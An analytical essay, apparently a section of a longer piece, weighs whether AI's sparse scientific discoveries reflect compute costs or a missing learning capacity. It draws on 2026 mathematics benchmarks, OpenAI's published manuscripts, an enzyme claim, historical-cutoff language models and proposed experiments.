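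In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern suggested two reasons why models that knew so much had discovered so little. The first is that a trained model can't learn from its experience. He compares it to a person who can't form new memories, and says he knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The second is that people never stop thinking, so an idea about an old problem can come to them while they are resting or doing something else, whereas a model works only when prompted.

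He proposes a program that would imitate this:

1. It picks two facts at random from a store of knowledge.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful.
4. The program adds the good results to the store, where it can combine them with other facts later.

This would waste most of its compute, because nearly all pairs of facts have nothing interesting in common. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. If examining each pair cost a tenth of a cent, examining them all once would cost $500 million. Gwern roughly guesses, based on people, that background thinking could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. He expects few customers to pay that for an occasional insight, though AI companies might pay it to create training data for cheaper models.

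The software engineer Sean Goedecke built a simple version. Getting a model to supply random facts was surprisingly hard, so he asked it for lists of facts about one discipline after another. The program produced a few promising ideas that were new to him, but he set the project aside, at least for now.

Gwern calls background thinking a missing capability, but his remedy is a short program that runs existing models many more times. If that worked, it would support the view that the obstacle is the price of compute. The 2026 results show that a model can solve important problems without background thinking, at least when someone else supplies the problem. Background thinking might still matter for noticing which questions to ask.

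### Open problems on a fixed budget

By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described recent results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. But the companies behind most of these results had disclosed little about their failures. In August, for instance, OpenAI announced ten results and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

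Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure the success rate properly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked the open Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and turned them into 68 conjectures. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. All were open in August 2026, so no model could have memorised a full solution.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of compute and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers and use software for calculations. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other leading models solved none.

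Epoch also let Astra make further attempts, often with more money. The table combines them with the original run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

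These attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra solved two and a half times as many problems for about 11 times the money. Some of the money was spent solving the same problems again, so a more careful plan might have achieved more.

More compute clearly did lead to some discoveries. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, three attempts give it a 70% chance. But if its chance is one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance, which would cost $900,000 at $300 each. Nobody knows how many of the 56 unsolved conjectures have odds that low, and some may have been beyond Astra at any price.

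A newer model made more difference than repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute or data went into training the model behind that release, so this result doesn't show which of the two made the model better.

One of Astra's results is on Problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Its proof constructs the sets from a series of matrices, which are grids of numbers. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted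 it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found this more natural.

A solution can be new without containing a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. They had checked the repeated solutions only superficially, but believe that Astra's six solutions to problem 74 used three different arguments. Astra therefore doesn't seem to have depended on one lucky guess for that problem. The results don't yet show, however, that it formed a new concept.

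The test may also understate what models can do, because a correct proof can be very hard to write in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier solution that took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that solved many of these problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. Zvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

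OpenAI says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That figure seems to leave out failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. That is still modest for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

One manuscript claims a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with implications for how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a person who had done this would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

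Checking the manuscripts has been much slower than writing them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

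A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

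The Navier–Stokes result is also weaker evidence of independent discovery. Mathematicians were already close to a solution, and two who were working on it alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and about $15 million of computing, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denied the allegations. It has since announced further results, including a disproof of a long-held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also claims to have partly solved another $1 million problem about the theory behind particle physics, but is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

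If the Lean statements match the original problems, OpenAI's model has produced many new results, even if every proof without a Lean version is wrong. That is enough to refute the claim that a system needing more data than people do can't make discoveries.

Mathematicians have learned less from the results than one might expect. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians value new concepts largely because they can be used on other problems. If these proofs contain such concepts, someone still has to find and explain them.

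### An enzyme and two research projects

Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A group of 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picking out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowing them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

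Most of this was search, and it used a lot of compute. The agents worked a total of about 20,000 hours, or ten working years for one person, on an analysis that Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Noticing the pattern was closer to the kind of insight that people doubt AI can have, since nobody had asked for that particular pattern.

But Anthropic doesn't yet know what the sequences do, and outside experts called the finding early and incremental. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and discussed their unpublished findings with Claude. He worries that Anthropic trained Claude on those conversations. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it didn't train Claude on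 users' conversations and knew of no earlier published work. If that is right, Claude made the discovery independently but not first. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account without access to the training data.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both resulting studies. This suggests that being able to run experiments isn't enough to produce good research. However, two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Astra.

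### Why successes cluster where checking is cheap

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries up to August. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and discoveries in mathematics had accelerated less. In both fields, a computer can often check whether an answer works.

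Automatic checking helps in training, because developers can score millions of attempts and so give models far more practice. It also helps when a model is trying to discover something. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right. Then 300 attempts will usually include about three correct proofs, which a computer can easily pick out. Without a computer check, an expert would have to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find them. The pattern may also come partly from how quickly results can be confirmed. A Lean proof can settle a mathematical claim within hours, while biologists may need years to establish what an enzyme does.

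Both readings can explain the pattern. If models lack a capacity, it could be the judgement that lets a good scientist drop most bad ideas before testing them. Automatic checking makes up for poor judgement, so models would do best where it is available. On the compute-cost reading, a developer can make discoveries by spending money on compute where checking is cheap, but in biology the laboratory work takes time and money however clever the researcher is.

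METR's third finding fits neither explanation neatly. METR saw no dramatic acceleration in discovering optimisations, such as faster methods for a calculation, although testing those often takes little compute too. Earlier researchers may already have found most of the easy ones, or AI companies may be keeping new ones to themselves. Either way, being able to test ideas with little compute doesn't seem to be enough to speed up discovery dramatically.

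Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't show that the question was worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures only how well AI solves problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Models may have some ability to find good questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this.

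### Can AI solve its own data problem?

AI companies plan to have automated researchers solve the data problem, and Dwarkesh asks whether systems that learn so inefficiently can do it. Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. He thinks many people reason clumsily about this, either dismissing the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assuming that "God pops out the other end". He left his own answer for a later post.

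The plan isn't circular, because a company could use enormous amounts of data to train an AI researcher, and that researcher would have to find the better method only once. Machine learning also has plenty of data to train on, including a large published literature and a lot of public code.

Data efficiency is also fairly easy to measure. In the Slowrun contest, for example, each entry gets a single score, and a run in the one-hour track takes about 8 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the $220,000 that Epoch spent on Erdős problems would pay for about 9,000 runs. An AI system could use them to try small changes and combinations of known methods, much as the human entrants do. With so many tries, some changes would look good by luck, so the final test would need fresh text.

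Exploring methods very different from today's would cost much more. One pass over 100 million words with Gwern's largest proposed network would take about 74,000 GPU-hours on a chip doing 3 × 10^14 operations a second, which would cost about $220,000 at the same price. An automated researcher that dropped runs with poor early scores would probably drop this one, since Gwern expects good results only late in training.

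The answer may therefore depend on what the missing method is. If it is a long list of good loss functions, as Marblestone suggests, searching for them would suit AI systems' current strengths. If it is Byrnes's simple core of intelligence, finding it may take a new concept. The results of 2026 give much less reason to expect current systems to come up with one, though they don't rule it out.

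## Tests that could separate the two readings

Supporters of either reading can explain away almost any result. If a model fails, someone who blames the price of compute can say it needed more compute or a better algorithm. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody can try every algorithm with unlimited compute. If a model succeeds, someone who believes in a missing capacity can say its training data must have contained something similar. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies keep their training data secret.

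### Holding the data fixed and raising the compute

Researchers could keep the data and the algorithm the same, increase the compute, and measure performance. If performance approaches the human level, the price of compute explains the gap on that task. If it levels off well below, those methods lack something that people have and that more compute won't supply.

Before the test, the researchers would have to name the data, the methods, the human score and the maximum compute they will use. People who expect a plateau would also have to say in advance what evidence would convince them that the training data was clean. Such a test could check the claim that known methods would close most of the gap, but not the claim that some possible algorithm would. No experiment can refute the second claim, so it doesn't help with forecasting.

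It is hard to keep the algorithm the same while adding compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives the loss of a single well-tuned model trained on 200 million tokens as 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is within 0.04 of the 3.43 limit, so making the model ten times larger would barely lower it. But averaging the predictions of three small models trained on the same text beat this limit. A plateau is therefore evidence only against the training recipe that produced it. A fair test would fix a list of methods and a procedure for tuning them, and let the researchers combine the methods as compute grows.

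Performance could also still be rising slowly when the money runs out. The researchers would then have to extrapolate, and the price of reaching human-level performance would matter more than whether it was possible.

### A child's worth of text

In the simplest version of the test, researchers would train a model on about 100 million words and keep adding compute. They could afford to match the compute a child's brain uses by age 12 if each synapse does ten operations a second, which is the low estimate. That is about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 185,000 hours on a chip doing 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would cost about $560,000. At 10,000 operations a second per synapse, it would cost about $560 million.

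Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with 10 and 100 times as much text, to see whether a training recipe changes the exponent relating loss to data or only reduces the text needed by a constant proportion. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/D^0.25, where D is the amount of text. Reducing it to a tenth then takes 10,000 times as much text, even with a recipe that makes each token as useful as five. If the exponent were 0.5, it would take only 100 times as much.

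So far, experiments of this kind have found roughly a fivefold saving and hardly any change in the exponent. This is some evidence for a missing capacity, but the models were small. The ceiling that Qin and colleagues found applies only to repeated and paraphrased text, so another known method might keep improving.

A model that writes extra training text could also spoil the test if it had learned from trillions of other tokens, so it would have to start from the same 100 million words. People are poor at predicting the next token, so the researchers should test conversation and everyday knowledge as well as loss.

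### The same experience for both learners

Researchers could separate the two readings by repeating the experiments on newborn chicks and on one child's recordings, keeping the experience the same but using far more compute.

One test would be to train a network on everything a child sees and hears in three years. If, with enough compute, it came to understand objects and simple conversation as well as the child, much of the original gap would have come from comparing a child who lives in the world with a model that only reads about it. If it levelled off well below the child, a shortage of experience would be a poor explanation, though the child would still have had the advantage of choosing what to do.

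The main difficulty is that evolution has partly shaped a child's brain before learning begins, so a network may plateau because it lacks some innate preference rather than because it learns badly. Researchers could check by adding likely preferences, such as an interest in faces, one at a time while keeping compute the same. They would also need to record far more of a child's waking life than the earlier experiment did.

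### A task that nobody has seen

Researchers could also equalise the comparison by teaching educated adults and trained models something new to both. They could invent a small language after a model's training had ended, keep it secret, and teach it to both from the same examples. They would test both on new sentences during the lessons, and again a week later without access to the lessons. They would then repeat the experiment with more compute for the model, which could use it to write itself exercises or train on its own notes.

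ARC-AGI-3 is already close to such a test for short-term learning. But once GPT-6 Astra could keep its memory, it scored above 96% both with no reasoning and with maximum reasoning, which left little room for extra compute to improve the score. The number game isn't new enough, because Bazigaran and Sohn took their examples from a dataset published in 2016, which o1-mini could have seen in training.

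Their analysis does suggest how more compute could help. People's answers fitted a statistical model that averages over many possible rules, while o1-mini's better fitted one that picks the rule that explains the examples most tightly. When the only example is a single number, the tightest rule is just that number, which would explain why o1-mini rarely accepted any others. A developer could have o1-mini list many rules and weigh them, which would take more compute but no more examples.

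An example with invented numbers shows how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose people need 20 examples of the new language to reach 80% accuracy, while the model needs 1,280 at the lowest level of compute, 320 with 100 times as much compute, and 80 with 10,000 times as much.

Before the test, a forecaster considers the two readings equally likely. She thinks a steady fall like this had a 60% chance of happening if known methods only need more compute, but a 15% chance if they lack a capacity. The result is four times as likely on the compute reading, so her odds for that reading rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50% to 80%.

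Now suppose the model had needed 1,280, 700 and 650 examples. If she gave that pattern a 10% chance under the compute-cost reading and a 60% chance under the missing-capacity reading, the odds would be 1:6 and her probability for the compute-cost reading would fall to 14%.

A favourable result would be weaker evidence if there were doubts about the training data. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer had trained the model on similar invented languages, and that this would make a steady fall 60% likely even if a capacity were missing. The chance of a steady fall on the missing-capacity reading is then 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 60%, or 28.5%. The forecaster should then raise their confidence in the compute reading only to 68%.

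Even a clear result could leave the price far too high. If the trend continued, the model would need a million times the original compute to match people. If teaching the first version one small language cost $1,000, matching people in that language would cost $1 billion.

### Training only on old text

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggests testing for discovery by training a system only on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a version with a cut-off of 1911. Hassabis says that for now "the answer is clearly no", though he doesn't cite an experiment. He considers it an open question whether larger versions of today's models could reach AGI, and wouldn't be surprised if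 a few more breakthroughs were needed.

The cut-off year makes a big difference. In 1907 Einstein published the starting idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. A model with a 1910 cut-off could have read the first paper, and one with a 1911 cut-off might have read both.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but can't invent a new kind of explanation. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had few observations to work from. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that a model could probably derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. A model that had read Einstein's 1907 paper could therefore pass Hassabis's test without refuting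 Zahavy. Ending the training data in 1906 would better test whether a model can invent those assumptions itself.

Several groups have built models with early cut-offs:

- **GPT-1905** has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens. Its model card, *GPT-1905*, says that it knows of Max Planck's early work but not of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time.
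- **TypewriterLM** has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *A Language Model from 1913*.
- **Talkie** has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described it in *Introducing talkie*.

All three are probably much too weak for the test. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Talkie scored 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77%. Luo and colleagues also asked about events before each model's cut-off. Talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 35% of them, and TypewriterLM for 6%.

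Modern tests do make these models look worse than they are. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Scanning errors also make training less efficient. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

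Levine and colleagues therefore trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and training compute as Talkie but trained on text from today's web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but about half the difference disappeared when they left out questions that made no sense in 1930. If the modern twin can't do original physics either, the old model's failure to find general relativity is no evidence about learning from little data.

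In something closer to a test of learning, they also showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from decades later, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly as training compute grew. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One model, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. These runs don't fully meet the criterion, because larger models usually also see more text, but the slow improvement is worth tracking in larger models.

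### Keeping the future out

A single modern physics book in the training text could invalidate the test. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its text was supposed to end in 1930. TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals that a library had filed under the year the series began. Each model described fewer than 1% of later events correctly, but even with so low an average, one leaked page could contain the answer.

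Researchers often check a model's training cut-off by measuring how much harder descriptions of later events are for it to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, shows that this check is imprecise. Later years were harder for the model to predict, but the difficulty began rising before its 1840 cut-off because most of the court chronicles in its training text ended in 1820. Other models of old Chinese text showed a similar rise whether or not their training text stopped in 1840.

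Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade Talkie's answers. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if nearly all its words came from the old passage it was based on. Researchers can't avoid the problem by telling a modern model to forget everything after 1910, since *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

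The amount of surviving text is a deeper problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Less would be available from before 1906. A historical model as strong as today's best would first require much more data-efficient training. A success would therefore be strong evidence against a missing capacity, but a failure would be hard to interpret.

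General relativity is also an unreasonable test of whether a model matches people, because nearly every physicist of the time failed to discover it. A series of easier discoveries would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from soon after 1930, such as the helicopter and the photocopier. Researchers could give hints one at a time and compare how many a model needs with how many a student needs.

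Researchers have at least two ways to test stronger models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn famous discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, although a model might still recognise the discoveries. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggests using a recent discovery that the model can't yet know about. This would work even with the best models available, provided that no early draft or closely related paper had reached the training data.

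### Gwern's very large network

Gwern would train a very large network with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, then test it on hard arithmetic and small adversarial images. An adversarial image is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misidentify it. He writes that the best defences are still weak and tend to make networks worse at other things. He expects his network to be immune because it would have learned general rules instead of shortcuts.

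A success would be ambiguous if researchers trained only that one network. They could divide the credit between size and method by training four on the same data:

| | Ordinary training | Gwern's training |
|---|---|---|
| **Small network** | The usual result | Shows what the method does without size |
| **Very large network** | Shows what size does without the method | Gwern's proposal |

If the very large network did just as well with ordinary training, the obstacle would be the cost of large networks. If the small network did well with Gwern's training, current methods would be missing something that takes little compute to use. If only the combination worked, each side would be partly right, since developers would need both a new method and a great deal of compute.

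A failure would mean much less, because there are many ways to vary a learning rate and the researchers might have chosen a bad one. They should also repeat the comparison with several amounts of data, because resisting altered images is not the same as learning from little data.

### Predictions

The table assumes that the compute-cost reading means known methods would close most of the gap.

| Test | If compute is the obstacle | If a capacity is missing | Main confounder | Progress |
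|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, rising compute | Performance approaches the human level | It levels off well below, with a constant saving and the same exponent | Badly tuned settings, or helper models that have read other text | Several small experiments |
| Equal starting knowledge | More compute lets a machine match a person or animal | A gap remains at every level of compute | Innate knowledge and preferences | A few narrow skills, with little variation in compute |
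| Newly invented task | The model needs fewer examples as compute rises, down to the human number | It stops improving while it still needs many more than people | Practice on similar tasks in training | Partly done, mostly for short-term learning |
| Historical cut-off | Discoveries become possible as compute rises on the same old text | The model can derive results but not invent the ideas behind them | Leaks, and models too weak to test | Early models exist, but none is strong enough |
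| Gwern's network | Size helps a great deal even with ordinary training | Size helps little without a new method | Poor choice of learning rates | Proposed |

### How the results should change forecasts

If known methods reached human performance on a child's worth of text at a price companies could pay, forecasters should expect AI to arrive sooner in fields where data is scarce, and should raise their estimates of the hardware needed for training. Limits on compute would look more useful than if Byrnes were right about a single gaming GPU.

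If performance kept rising but human level still required more compute than was available, when AI got there would depend on how quickly compute grew. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. If compute kept growing at that rate, a thousandfold shortfall would take about five years to close and a millionfold one about ten. Limits on chips, electricity and money may keep compute from growing that fast for that long.

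A clear plateau should make forecasts later and less certain for work that depends on learning from little data, because nobody knows when someone will find a better algorithm. It should also widen estimates of the hardware needed in both directions, since the new algorithm might run on one GPU or need more GPUs than any company has. Forecasts for work where companies can buy plenty of data should hardly change.

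If a network trained on a child's experience matched the child's abilities, timelines for automating office work wouldn't change much, since companies already have pretrained models for that. Robots might come sooner, though processing so much video would take a lot of hardware. If adding a few innate preferences closed the gap instead, progress could be faster without much more compute.

A model might match people on newly invented tasks only by using a lot of compute as it learned. AI could then take over fast-changing work, but each client would pay for that compute, so more of the hardware would go to running models than to training them. If models instead levelled off below human performance, people would keep their advantage in such work for longer.

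If a historical model invented a major theory, forecasters should expect AI to do scientific research sooner, including research on AI itself. They should also lower their estimates of the hardware needed, because the model's training text would be so limited. If a model as weak as today's failed, their forecasts should change almost not at all. Failure would be stronger evidence if a historical model failed at every level of hints while its modern twin was doing original research, though the twin's extra knowledge might explain part of the difference.

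If Gwern's network worked, training would need enormous clusters, and running the trained network would take a lot of memory unless developers could compress it. One failed run should change forecasts very little, and progress might look sudden from outside because he expects the network to score badly until late in training.
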